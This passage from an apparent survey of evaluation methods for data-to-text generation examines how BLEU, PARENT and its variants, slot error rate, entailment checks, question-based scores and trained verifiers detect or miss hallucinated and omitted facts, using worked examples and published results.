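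Another of their experiments shows how much BLEU depends on facts that are missing from the table. A version of BART trained to write from a plan, which listed the records in the order in which the reference mentions them, scored 29.1 with only the plan as input. When the input also included entities that appeared in the test reference but not in the table, the score rose to 53.3. Some of the gain came from longer texts, which averaged 82 tokens instead of 61. In real use, there would be no reference to take these extra entities from.

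Divergent references therefore cause problems in both training and testing, and each problem makes the other harder to notice. A model trained on them learns to add unsupported facts of a certain kind, and BLEU then compares its output with references that contain the same kind of facts. The model usually gets the details wrong, as in the Grateful Dead example, but it still matches more of the surrounding words than a model that doesn't add such facts.

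This also makes it hard to judge attempts to clean the data. Filippova trained a model on the cleanest 20% of WikiBio, and BLEU fell from 41.0 to 31.9. Filippova left this model out of the human evaluation because its PARENT recall was also low. That may well have been the right decision, but the BLEU score was poor evidence for it.

Cleaning the training references can also make a model omit facts and write less fluently. Rebuffel and colleagues trained their filtered model on references after deleting every word that looked unsupported, which often left incomplete sentences. The model's entire description of Wayne Dynes was that he "is a professor", although the table also lists him as a historian and an encyclopedist. Annotators found that its texts covered 4.07 table cells on average, compared with 4.46 for the multi-branch model, and were less fluent.

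An easier way to deal with divergence is to identify unsupported words and let the model learn which ones they are. The simplest method flags every word that does not occur in the table, but some of these words are legitimate inferences. One WikiBio reference describes Ozren Nedoklan as "a yugoslav footballer and manager", while the table lists only clubs and the years in which he managed them. Filippova's preferred method compares two language models, one with access to the table and one without. If the table gives a person's occupation as writer but no nationality, the first model will give "writer" a high probability after "is a". The second will not, so it will give "French" a slightly higher probability than the first does. When the model without the table gives a word the higher probability, the word probably has no support in the data. This method flagged no words in the Nedoklan reference,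 because the clubs and management years made "footballer" and "manager" likely.

Larger models do not seem immune to divergence, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) sorted test examples into five groups by how much the reference differed from the data. Factual consistency scores fell as the difference grew for both small and large models, although the large ones scored higher throughout. But at least one of the four scores compared names in the output with names in the reference, so even a perfectly faithful text would score lower if the reference added names that were not in the data. The study also varied only the test examples, so it can't show what the models had learned from divergent references in training.

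### Where BLEU works better

BLEU was designed for references that are much more closely tied to their source. Papineni and colleagues list "good quality human reference translations" as one of its two requirements, and a good translation contains nearly everything in the original and little else. BLEU worked very well under these conditions. In a test on Chinese texts translated into English by three systems and two people, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings by native English speakers. Five translators are very few, and including people widened the differences in quality, but tests with other languages gave similar results.

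WebNLG comes close to these conditions, because its writers had to express all the triples and add nothing. Dhingra and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of nine systems from the 2017 WebNLG challenge, using up to three references for each of 223 inputs. BLEU correlated at 0.775 with ratings of how well the texts matched the triples' meaning, so it does contain some information about faithfulness. With clean references, a system that invents or drops many facts will match fewer n-grams than one that does not.

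The correlations with grammar (0.858) and fluency (0.811) were higher than the correlation with meaning (0.775). The systems used a wide range of methods, and a few weak ones can raise all three correlations, as the previous section explained. Even across such a mixed group, a correlation of 0.775 leaves about 40% of the variation in the meaning ratings unexplained.

Several references help with paraphrases. If one of them began "Near All Bar One is a coffee shop called Clowns", the faithful paraphrase in the earlier table would score much higher than 0.50. But extra references can only add matches, so the sentence rated 1 out of 5 would still score at least 0.86.

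BLEU is thus most useful for finding a clearly broken system in a dataset with clean references, and much less useful for choosing between good systems, whose errors are rare. In a long text that otherwise copies the reference, one wrong word in every hundred lowers BLEU by only about 2.5 points out of 100, while the harmless rewording of the Clowns sentence lowered it by 50 points.

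## How PARENT uses the table, and what it still misses

PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) scores a generated text against both its table and the reference text. Dhingra and colleagues designed it to handle references that diverge from the table, like the one for the drummer Michael Dahlquist, where BLEU scored a text with an invented band higher than one with a correct birthplace.

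Like BLEU, PARENT counts n-grams of one to four words. For precision, an n-gram in the text gets credit if the reference or the table supports it, so a system can safely mention a table fact that the reference leaves out. For recall, PARENT gives most weight to the parts of the reference that the table supports, so a system loses little by omitting facts that are not in the table.

### Estimating support from the table

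PARENT first scores how well the table supports an n-gram *g*. Dhingra and colleagues call this score the entailment probability, *w*(*g*), and offer two simple ways to estimate it.

The word-overlap version takes the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, including its headings:

$$w(g) = \frac{\text{number of words of } g \text{ that occur in the table}}{n}$$

For Dahlquist's table, "drummer from Seattle" gets 2/3, because "from" is the only word not in the table.

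The co-occurrence version can also give credit to words that are missing from the table. It uses the training data to estimate how likely a text is to contain the word *g*ⱼ when the table contains the word *v*. It keeps the highest value over all the words in the table, then takes the geometric mean over the n-gram:

$$w(g) = \Big(\prod_{j=1}^{n} \max_{v}\, P(g_j \mid v)\Big)^{1/n}$$

This version could learn that "drums" in a table supports "drummer" in a text. However, it learns from the reference texts, which may include information that their tables lack. If references about drummers often name a band, the word "drummer" in a table will lend some support to "band" in a text, even when the table doesn't name one.

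### From n-grams to a score

Let *c*(*g*) be the number of times an n-gram occurs in the generated text, *r*(*g*) the number of times it occurs in the reference, and *m*(*g*) the smaller of the two. Precision for n-grams of length *n* is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_g \big[m(g) + (c(g)-m(g))\,w(g)\big]}{\sum_g c(g)}$$

An n-gram that matches the reference gets full credit, and any other n-gram gets *w*(*g*). If *w*(*g*) were always zero, this would be BLEU's precision. The overall precision, *E*ₚ, is the geometric mean of the precisions for the four n-gram lengths.

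Recall has two parts. The first compares the text with the reference and weights each n-gram by its support in the table:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_g m(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_g r(g)\,w(g)}$$

"Silkworm", the name of Dahlquist's band, has a weight of zero as a single word, so omitting it does not lower the score at that length. PARENT again takes the geometric mean over the four lengths to get *E*ᵣ(*R*).

The second part measures how much of the table the text covers. For each record, PARENT finds the longest sequence of words from the record's value that appears in the text in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the value and averages the results over all *K* records:

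$$E_r(T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{value}_k,\ \text{text})}{\text{length of value}_k}$$

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two parts. The final score for a text is the harmonic mean of precision and the combined recall:

$$E_r = E_r(R)^{\,1-\lambda}\, E_r(T)^{\,\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{PARENT} = \frac{2\,E_p\,E_r}{E_p+E_r}$$

A system's score is the average of the scores of all its texts. If a text has several references, PARENT uses the one that gives the highest score. It replaces zeros in the geometric means with 0.00001.

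Researchers can tune λ to match human ratings if they have any. Otherwise, Dhingra and colleagues suggest setting 1 − λ to the share of the table that the reference covers. On WikiBio this gives an average λ of 0.6, so recall depends more on the table than on the reference. In WebNLG, references often cover the whole table, which makes λ zero, so the table has no direct role in recall.

### The drummer again

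These are the scores for the three Dahlquist texts from the previous section. The components are calculated using word overlap, λ = 0.5 and a table split into eight records (name, date and place of birth, date and place of death, genre, occupation and instrument), without the age in brackets. With these settings, the formulas reproduce the published PARENT scores.

| Words after "was a drummer" | Precision | Reference recall | Table recall | Combined recall | PARENT |
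|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| none | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

PARENT gets the order right. The birthplace now raises the score, and the invented band lowers it.

But the wrong band lowers the final score by only 0.06, although precision falls by 0.18. The false sentence has slightly better recall than the sentence that stops at "drummer", because "in the" matches the reference. A reader who saw only the score of 0.76 would have no reason to suspect that the text names the wrong band.

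### Agreement with human judges

To test PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues collected the outputs of 16 systems for 1,100 WikiBio tables. Crowdworkers made 8,800 comparisons, each time choosing the better of two texts for the same table. The researchers used these choices to calculate a human score for each system, then measured how well the human scores correlated with the automatic ones.

They did this separately for two groups. One had four different types of system, including a template, and the other had 13 settings of the same neural model.

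| Score | Four types of system | 13 settings of one model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| BLEU with table values as extra references | 0.688 | 0.587 | 0.638 |
| facts extracted from the text, compared with the table | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT, co-occurrence | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT, word overlap | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

PARENT is clearly better than BLEU here. Its lead over the extraction method comes entirely from the first group, where each correlation is calculated from only four systems. Tuning λ on the human judgements raised the average to 0.913, but that figure is optimistic because the test used the same judgements.

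The crowdworkers had to weigh naturalness, faithfulness and informativeness together in a single choice, so these correlations don't directly measure how well PARENT detects hallucination. When Dhingra and colleagues removed table recall from the formula, the average correlation fell from 0.838 to 0.328. Much of the agreement therefore depends on rewarding texts that include more of the table. Removing *w*(*g*) had a larger effect, reducing the correlation to 0.168.

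PARENT was much less reliable for individual texts. Given two texts about the same table, the word-overlap version scored the crowdworker's choice higher 59.8% of the time, and the co-occurrence version 60.6%. The figure for BLEU was 55.6%, and guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from careless or unusual choices, but using PARENT to decide which of two texts to publish would be unwise.

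Later tests show a similar difference between systems and single texts. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared PARENT and BLEU scores with human ratings of meaning from the 2017 WebNLG challenge. Across whole systems, the correlation with human ratings was 0.88 for PARENT and 0.77 for BLEU. For individual texts, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.78, and PARENT and BLEU tied on both of the rank correlations reported.

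PARENT may also work less well for fluent modern systems. *Data-QuestEval* (2021) introduced a score based on generating and answering questions about the data and the text. Of the scores tested, including PARENT, only this one correlated significantly with ratings of meaning on WikiBio outputs from then-recent systems that wrote almost as fluently as people.

### Swapping two teams' scores

The word-overlap version checks whether a word occurs in the table, but not which record it belongs to. This small table has four records:

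| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| home team | Pacers |
| home points | 99 |
| visiting team | Celtics |
| visiting points | 105 |

Suppose one system writes "Celtics 105, Pacers 99" and another writes "Celtics 99, Pacers 105". If we ignore the comma, every word of both texts is in the table, so each n-gram has *w*(*g*) = 1 and precision is 1 for both. Both texts also contain all four values, so table recall is 1 too, even though the second text has the wrong winner.

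Only reference recall could differ between the two texts, and whether it does depends on the reference. If the reference is "The Celtics defeated the host Pacers", which doesn't give the score, both texts match it equally well and get the same PARENT score.

If the reference is "Celtics 105, Pacers 99", the false text shares no two-word sequence with it and scores 0.03 with λ = 0.5. But the true text "Pacers 99, Celtics 105" scores only 0.10, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. PARENT penalises both texts mainly for their word order. In a long report, a swap would hardly affect the PARENT score, as with BLEU.

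Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation*, warn that PARENT is unreliable for tables with several entities, such as those in RotoWire. The sentence "James Harden scored 20 points" could get a high PARENT score if any player in the game had scored 20. Each game has hundreds of records, so most plausible numbers probably occur somewhere in the table.

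The co-occurrence version has the same weakness. It checks whether some word in the table makes "20" likely, and a 20 in another player's row is enough.

### Credit for unsupported facts in the reference

An n-gram that matches the reference gets full credit even if the table doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues accepted this because they thought a system was unlikely to produce the same extra words as the reference by chance. As they point out, a system that sees only Dahlquist's table would be unlikely to generate "Silkworm".

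A large language model might reproduce a WikiBio reference from memory, because the references are the first sentences of Wikipedia articles and the web text these models are trained on usually includes Wikipedia. If a model had memorized Dahlquist's article and reproduced the reference exactly, its precision would be 1 and its PARENT score 0.87. The text with the birthplace scores lower, at 0.84, although the table supports everything in it and does not mention Silkworm, which appears in the reference.

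An experiment by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggests how much a system could gain in this way. They gave a version of BART the entities that appeared in the test reference but not in the table, which raised its PARENT score from 57.8 to 66.1 out of 100, the highest in their study. A model that had memorized the articles perfectly would have a similar advantage. They recommend PARENT over BLEU for such data, but warn that it also rewards hallucinated content that occurs in the reference.

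In ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues tested two versions of a model called BERT-to-BERT. One was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, including the original versions of the test sentences, and the other only on books. On tables with headings unlike those in the fine-tuning data, the two had almost equal PARENT scores, 46.8 and 46.7. But human raters found 66.6% of the first model's sentences faithful, compared with 74.2% for the model pretrained only on books.

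PARENT therefore missed a considerable difference in faithfulness, but probably not because it gave credit for memorised facts. The raters accepted any statement that either the table or a reference supported, so the extra errors they found were not in the references. ToTTo's annotators had also deleted unsupported material from the references, so a model would gain little by remembering the original sentences. The comparison does not show how often models reproduce unsupported facts from WikiBio references. Today's much larger models probably do so for well-known people, but that is an inference.

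Even without memorisation, a system can guess common words correctly. If the table gives no nationality and the reference contains "American", a model that always writes "American" gets full credit for the word.

### Paraphrases lose credit

Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment models are not sensitive to paraphrases. The coffee shop from the previous sections shows how much this can matter. The reference is "Clowns is a coffee shop near All Bar One, and customers give it a rating of 3 out of 5." With word overlap, λ = 0.5 and punctuation ignored, the formulas give these results:

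| Text | Precision | Combined recall | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with "1 out of 5" (false) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| "All Bar One has a coffee shop nearby called Clowns, which customers score three out of five." (true) | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The true sentence loses precision for words such as "nearby", "three" and "five", since neither the table nor the reference contains them. Its recall is so low mainly because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. Unlike BLEU, PARENT scores each text in a test set separately, so every text of this kind adds a very low score to the average.

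The co-occurrence version can help with precision, because it could learn that "3" in the table supports "three" in the text. On WebNLG, where texts paraphrase their data more, Dhingra and colleagues found that this version correlated better with human ratings on average. It does not solve the recall problem, because reference recall still requires exact matches. Extra references would help more, as they do with BLEU.

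### How recall can hide hallucination

PARENT is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so better recall can make up for worse precision. A system with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.60 scores 0.65, while one with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50 scores 0.64. The second system ranks lower, even though it might hallucinate far less. Ji and colleagues accordingly describe PARENT as a general measure, like BLEU, and not one specifically for hallucination.

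This happened in an experiment where Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained BART on either random examples or the examples whose references had the fewest unmatched entities. PARENT is scored from 0 to 100.

| Training data used | Hallucinated entities per 100 tokens, random | Hallucinated entities per 100 tokens, cleanest | PARENT, random | PARENT, cleanest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7 | 1.5 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
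| 5% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 2.0 | 52.7 | 59.6 |

With 5% or 10% of the data, PARENT reflected the fall in hallucination better than BLEU did, rising by about seven points while BLEU dropped by more than half. With 1% of the data, however, PARENT went down even though the cleaner examples cut the rate of hallucinated entities by more than four fifths.

The model trained on the cleanest 1% covered 90.3% of the table's records, compared with 88.7% for the model trained on random examples. But its texts were much shorter, at 32 tokens instead of 50, while the texts in the dataset average 88. The shorter texts probably lost so much recall against the reference that the gain in precision could not make up for it. This is an inference, because the study doesn't report precision and recall separately.

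A system can also raise its PARENT score while writing worse text. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues used PARENT as a reward in training, alongside the usual loss. When they gave the reward almost all the weight (0.9987), PARENT scores rose significantly, but fluency dropped drastically and BLEU fell to less than half that of earlier models. They then reduced the weight to 0.9, and human raters found 94% of the model's texts fluent or mostly fluent.

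### Variants and what they repair

*Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces PARENT-T, a version of PARENT that does not use the reference. Its precision is the share of the text's words that also occur in the table, and its recall is the share of the table's words that occur in the text.

This fixes the problem with Silkworm. If we count single words and punctuation marks, the sentence that copies the reference has a precision of 0.55, while the one with the birthplace has 0.67. The Grateful Dead sentence falls to 0.48.

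A drawback of PARENT-T is that it counts ordinary words as unsupported, so even "was a" lowers the precision of a faithful sentence. Wang and colleagues' model had a precision of 62.9% under PARENT and 43.5% under PARENT-T, so matches with the reference accounted for about 19 percentage points. Some of these matches were unsupported facts and others were harmless words, but the two scores alone don't show how many there were of each. The choice of score also affects rankings. An older model had the highest precision under PARENT, at 63.9%, but came third under PARENT-T.

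PARENT-T cannot detect the swapped basketball scores either, because both texts consist entirely of words from the table. It would also give a perfect score to a system that only copied the table's values. Dhingra and colleagues included reference recall partly to give such systems low scores.

Parikh and colleagues adapt PARENT for ToTTo, where a sentence should describe only the highlighted cells. They calculate table recall from those cells alone, so a system does not lose credit for ignoring the rest of the table.

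Precision still uses the whole table, which makes sense because a correct sentence may need a heading or a total from elsewhere in the table. But a value from the wrong row also counts as supported. The sprinter Gabriele Becker finished seventh in the 100 metres at the 1995 World Championships and tenth at the 1992 World Junior Championships. A sentence saying she came "10th" in 1995 would get full word-overlap credit for the number.

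*Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) uses a simpler formula to check whether a language model has rewritten structured software bug reports accurately:

$$\text{PARENT}_{\text{table}} = 0.5\,E_p + 0.5\,E_r(T)$$

This removes reference recall, so the metric no longer penalises a text for being shorter than the reference or worded differently. But precision still gives credit for matching the reference. Replacing the harmonic mean with an ordinary average also lets high recall offset low precision more easily.

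The most useful change, and the easiest, is to report precision and recall separately. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues did this for WikiBio. Tian and colleagues' cautious model had 79.5% precision and 40.6% recall, while a competing model had 76.1% precision and 45.9% recall. The competing model had the higher combined score, 54.8 to 51.4, but someone mainly concerned about hallucination might reasonably prefer the cautious one.

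In the same study, PARENT precision agreed with human judgements better than PARENT recall did. The model trained with the PARENT reward had a precision of 80.0%, against 76.1% for the competing model, and raters found 72.6% of its sentences factual, against 58.3%. Its recall was also slightly higher, at 46.6% against 45.9%, yet raters counted fewer table rows in its sentences, an average of 4.22 against 4.45. This comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that PARENT recall is an imperfect measure of coverage. It does not show how much the reward itself helped, because the raters did not see the same model trained without it.

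Reporting only recall can be misleading, because recall measures how much a text covers and not how much it invents. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, trained models to prefer reference texts over versions with deliberately added errors, and reported PARENT recall as an indicator of faithfulness. But adding a false sentence to the end of a text can never lower its recall, because all the earlier matches remain.

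Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this measure. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of ToTTo sentences for faithfulness alone. They preferred the new method's sentence in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 15.2%, with no preference in the rest.

PARENT is still in use, and Priyanka and colleagues included its combined score in a 2026 comparison of recent models. On the 2017 version of WebNLG, it ranked a fine-tuned model first, although two language-model judges rated the prompted models as more faithful.

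## Automatic checks of a text against its data

PARENT checks whether the text's words appear in the table, so it can miss a false sentence made entirely of the table's words. Other automatic methods check the text's claims by extracting facts from it, testing whether the data entail it, asking questions about it, or running a program on the table.

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, give an example with two triples:

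- Blue Spice | eat type | pub
- Blue Spice | area | riverside

The text to check is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." It gives the correct area but omits that Blue Spice is a pub and adds the unsupported claim that children are welcome.

### Relation extraction

Wiseman and colleagues' extractor for basketball reports pairs every player, team or city in a sentence with every number or other possible value in that sentence. A neural network then predicts which type of record each pair expresses, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated. A program looks up the resulting record in the data.

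The sentence "The Celtics defeated the Pacers 105-99" contains four pairs of a team and a number. A good extractor labels Celtics–105 and Pacers–99 as points and the other two pairs as unrelated. If a text gives the Celtics 99 points, the extracted record does not match the data. This method can detect the swapped scores that PARENT missed.

The network learns from ordinary pairs of game data and reports, so nobody has to label the relations by hand. Sometimes the correct label is ambiguous, for example when a player had five rebounds and five assists and the report mentions a five. Training then rewards the network for the total probability it gives to all the matching types. For an entity *e*, a value *v* and the set *T*(*e*, *v*) of matching record types, the loss is

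$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{e,v} \log \sum_{t \in T(e,v)} P(t \mid e, v)$$

If no record matches, the correct label is "unrelated". Figures the reporter calculated, such as a winning margin, usually match no record, so the network learns to ignore them.

On reports held back from training, the extractor was over 90% accurate, but it recovered only about 60% of the recoverable relations in the records. If a report makes 20 claims of this kind and the extractor finds 12, the other eight go unchecked. The extractor probably misses unusual wordings more often than standard ones, which would make this gap more serious than if the unchecked claims were a random sample. It also skips claims without a suitable value, such as a win "in front of their home crowd".

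A similar extractor for restaurants would pair "Blue Spice" with "riverside", label the pair as an area and find it in the data. It would probably skip "bring your kids", which is not a value in the data. All the extracted facts would be correct, so the text would get a perfect accuracy score. The omission would show up only if someone also counted how many of the input's records the extractor found.

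### Slot error rate

In simple datasets such as E2E, every input draws on the same few attributes, known as slots. A program can search the text for each slot and count the errors. If the input has *N* slots, and the text omits *M* of them, adds *A* and gives a wrong value for *W*, the slot error rate is usually

$$\text{SER} = \frac{M + A + W}{N}$$

Some papers leave out one of these error types, so their rates are not always comparable. The rate can exceed 1 because a text can add any number of slots.

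The Blue Spice input has two slots, and the text omits one. If the program has a pattern that matches "bring your kids" to a value of the slot "family friendly", it also counts one addition, and the rate is 2/2, or 1. Without that pattern, it counts only the omission, and the rate is 0.5.

The quality of the patterns therefore matters a great deal. Dušek and Kasner found that a script written for the E2E challenge did not match "for all the family" to family-friendly, so it reported an omission in a correct text. In another text, it missed the added word "beautiful" because E2E has no slot for a restaurant's appearance. Such a script can find only the additions that its slots and patterns cover.

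The script works very well on predictable text. On 400 expert-labelled outputs from versions of one neural system, the published rates imply that it found all 38 faulty texts and wrongly rejected only two correct ones. On 200 texts written by people, which varied more in wording, it found all 80 faulty ones but also rejected 23 correct ones.

### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner wanted a check that would not need hand-written patterns for every phrase, so they used a model for natural language inference. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" case). They used RoBERTa without further training on data-to-text examples.

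The model takes sentences as input, so a simple template first turns each triple into one, such as "Blue Spice is a pub." To check for omissions, the method uses the whole text as the premise and tests whether it entails each fact. To check for hallucinations, it combines all the facts into one premise and tests whether they entail the whole text. A check passes if entailment is the most probable of the three labels.

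| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 | omission |
| text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | expressed |
| both facts | text | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 | hallucination |

All three results are right, but the model twice output "contradiction" where "neutral" would have been correct, since some pubs admit children. These mistakes do not affect the results because the method treats both labels as a failed check. However, they suggest that the model's labels do not reliably separate contradictions from unsupported additions.

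The method also identifies which facts are missing, but for hallucinations it only reports whether the text as a whole goes beyond the data. In a long text, someone would still have to find the unsupported part. For tasks such as RotoWire, the omission check also needs a list of the required facts.

The entailment check and the script agreed on whether a text contained an error in 93% of 13,230 outputs from the E2E challenge. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements and found that the entailment check was right in 45 and the script in 34. On WebNLG, the check agreed with crowdworkers' ratings in just over 75% of cases. The crowdworkers were wrong in 42 of 100 disagreements, sometimes because they had given a low rating to an accurate but clumsy text.

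Many of the method's mistakes came from the templates. One triple gave the language of the novel *Aenir* as English. The template turned this into "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", as if Aenir were a country, and the model then rejected the correct text "aenir is written in english". In another case, it rejected "adult only" as a description of a restaurant that was not family-friendly. Researchers using E2E generally accept this wording, but a restaurant can be unsuitable for families without banning children, so the rejection is defensible under a strict standard.

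The check was much weaker on varied text. It found 36 of the 38 faulty system outputs, with seven false alarms, but only 50 of the 80 faulty human-written texts, with 30 false alarms. Much of this weakness was due to a single value, "restaurant", which Dušek and Kasner describe as noisy. When they ignored it, the check found 97.6% of the faulty human-written texts, but its overall accuracy was still only 76.5%.

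Automatic checks can also be too lenient on small errors in otherwise accurate sentences. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* warns that a fluent sentence with one wrong name can still get a fairly high automatic score.

### Question answering

The question-based score from *Data-QuestEval* uses two models. One writes questions about the data, and the other tries to answer them from the text. They then do the same in reverse, with questions about the text and answers from the data.

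For Blue Spice, a question based on the data might be "What kind of place is Blue Spice?" The text doesn't answer it, which reveals the omission. The addition is found with a question based on the text, such as "Who can you bring to Blue Spice?", because the answer isn't in the data. The entailment check doesn't show which part of the text lacks support, but a failed question does.

Few datasets of questions about structured data were available to train the models to read tables, so the researchers generated questions from the reference texts of a data-to-text dataset and paired each question and its answer with the input data. They compared answers by similarity of meaning instead of exact wording, because a table may contain "France" where the text has "French".

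Divergent references could teach the answering model to give answers that its input does not contain. The model might then miss the same kind of hallucination when checking a text, although the paper does not test for this.

The questions can also be poor. One garbled output read "james craero watson is the discoverts of james patson and he died in california". The first model generated a question about where James Patson died, although "he" more naturally refers to Watson. The second model found no answer in the data, so the text correctly got a low score, though partly by luck.

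On WebNLG, the method's scores correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT. On WikiBio the correlation was only 0.18, so the scores account for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. When Efimov-Zhang and colleagues later tested the method on E2E outputs, it found only 14% of the texts that people had marked as missing something.

### Verifiers trained for the task

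The entailment model had not been trained on knowledge graphs. In *FactSpotter*, Zhang, Balalau and Manolescu (2023) instead trained a small language model specifically to decide whether a text expresses a given triple. They took correct examples, each pairing a triple with a reference text, from existing datasets. To create incorrect ones, they usually changed the triple and sometimes deleted words from the text. For the sentence "The Myth of Sisyphus was written by Albert Camus", one incorrect example changes the author in the triple to Simone de Beauvoir. Another keeps the triple but cuts the sentence to "The Myth of Sisyphus was written".

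FactSpotter gives each triple a score from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. On test examples made in the same way, it was right 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. For Blue Spice, it should score the area near 1 and the pub near 0, for an average of about 0.5. The claim about children has no triple, so FactSpotter does not check it. A text that stated both facts and invented ten more could still score close to 1.

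It is therefore surprising that, across the 16 systems in the 2020 WebNLG challenge, FactSpotter's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings of relevance, which measure whether a text describes only what is in the data. This is probably because the systems that added the most also omitted the most. The human ratings of relevance and coverage had a correlation of 0.93. A high correlation across systems doesn't show that a method can detect a particular type of error.

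In *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) fine-tuned an entailment model to estimate both precision and recall directly. For training, they added, removed or changed triples in WebNLG graphs, so they knew the correct scores from the number of changes. They also machine-translated the texts into five other languages, including Welsh and Maltese.

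Their model outputs only the scores and does not locate the errors. The Blue Spice text has an omission and an unrelated addition, and its correct precision and recall are both 0.5. They would also be 0.5 for "Blue Spice is a riverside café", which has a wrong value instead.

XQDT, the verifier by Efimov-Zhang and colleagues discussed earlier, lists each error and writes a new triple for anything in the text that is not in the data. For Blue Spice, it should label the area as correct and the pub as omitted, and add a triple such as "Blue Spice | family friendly | yes".

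### Why additions are harder to find

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of XQDT on WebNLG examples with artificial errors. They also prompted language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, giving them definitions and examples of each error type. The table gives F1 scores (in percent), which combine the share of a model's error reports that were correct with the share of all errors that it reported.

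| Model | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 30.8 | 64.1 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 96.2 | 95.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 96.8 | 97.1 | 81.3 |

Every model in the table did worst at detecting extra facts. To find omissions, a model can look for each input triple in the text and copy any that are missing. The Blue Spice data require only two such checks. An added fact has no input triple, so the model has to identify every claim in the text, compare each with the data and write a new triple for any claim that is not in the data.

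The scoring makes this even harder, because a triple counts only if its subject, relation and object all exactly match the expected answer. A model that writes "welcomes children" when the expected relation is "family friendly" gets no credit, even though it has found the addition.

Fine-tuned models have an advantage here because they were trained on the dataset's names for its relations. On E2E, which has only seven relations compared with WebNLG's 411, the F1 score for extra facts rose to 97.9 for the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B and 35.7 for GPT-5.1. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also used the E2E data to test models trained only on WebNLG. Scores for extra facts stayed above 80 when similar wording was accepted, but were much lower when an exact match was required. GPT-5.1's score of 18.0 therefore probably understates how many additions it detected.

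### Do synthetic errors resemble real ones?

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created most of the errors by changing the data rather than the text. For example, one text says that ajoblanco, a Spanish soup, contains almond, which belongs to the order Rosales. Removing the triple about Rosales from the data makes that part of the text an addition. To create an omission, they added a triple that the text does not express. To create an incorrect fact, they changed one part of a triple or swapped its subject and object.

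This is an inexpensive way to produce many errors with known labels. In a manual check of 180 examples, 94% of the intended errors were valid and correctly labelled. However, 14% of the examples also contained an unlabelled error, so a verifier could be marked wrong for finding a real error.

Some of the artificial errors are too easy to detect. In one example, the text describes Clowns, the coffee shop from earlier sections, and the added triple marks a different restaurant, Strada, as not family-friendly. A verifier can catch this error just by checking whether the text mentions Strada. Another example contains the triple "high | price range | Wildwood", which makes Wildwood, a restaurant, the price range of "high". Real databases rarely contain such triples.

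Artificial additions are also unusually clear-cut, because each was originally a triple in the dataset. Real systems add vague praise, misleading comparisons and garbled names, which are hard to write as triples.

On real outputs from the E2E challenge, the fine-tuned verifiers did far worse at finding additions. Their F1 scores for deciding whether a text added anything were between 19 and 24, compared with 32 for the older entailment check. These low scores may partly reflect unreliable labels. Annotators barely agreed on which texts had additions (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.10), so even a perfect verifier would have scored badly. For missing or incorrect facts, where agreement was better, the verifiers scored about 76 and the entailment check 77.5.

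A better test used KELM, a collection of about 18 million texts that a language model had written from Wikidata triples. Annotators reviewed the errors that XQDT reported in a sample and marked any it had missed. The fine-tuned Qwen3 8B had an F1 score of 68.9 and GPT-5.1 had 68.1, a difference well within the margin of error. On the artificial WebNLG errors, they had averaged 90.9 and 59.2 across the three error types. The fine-tuned model's large lead on WebNLG was therefore mostly due to the test data, perhaps in part because it had learned the relation names.

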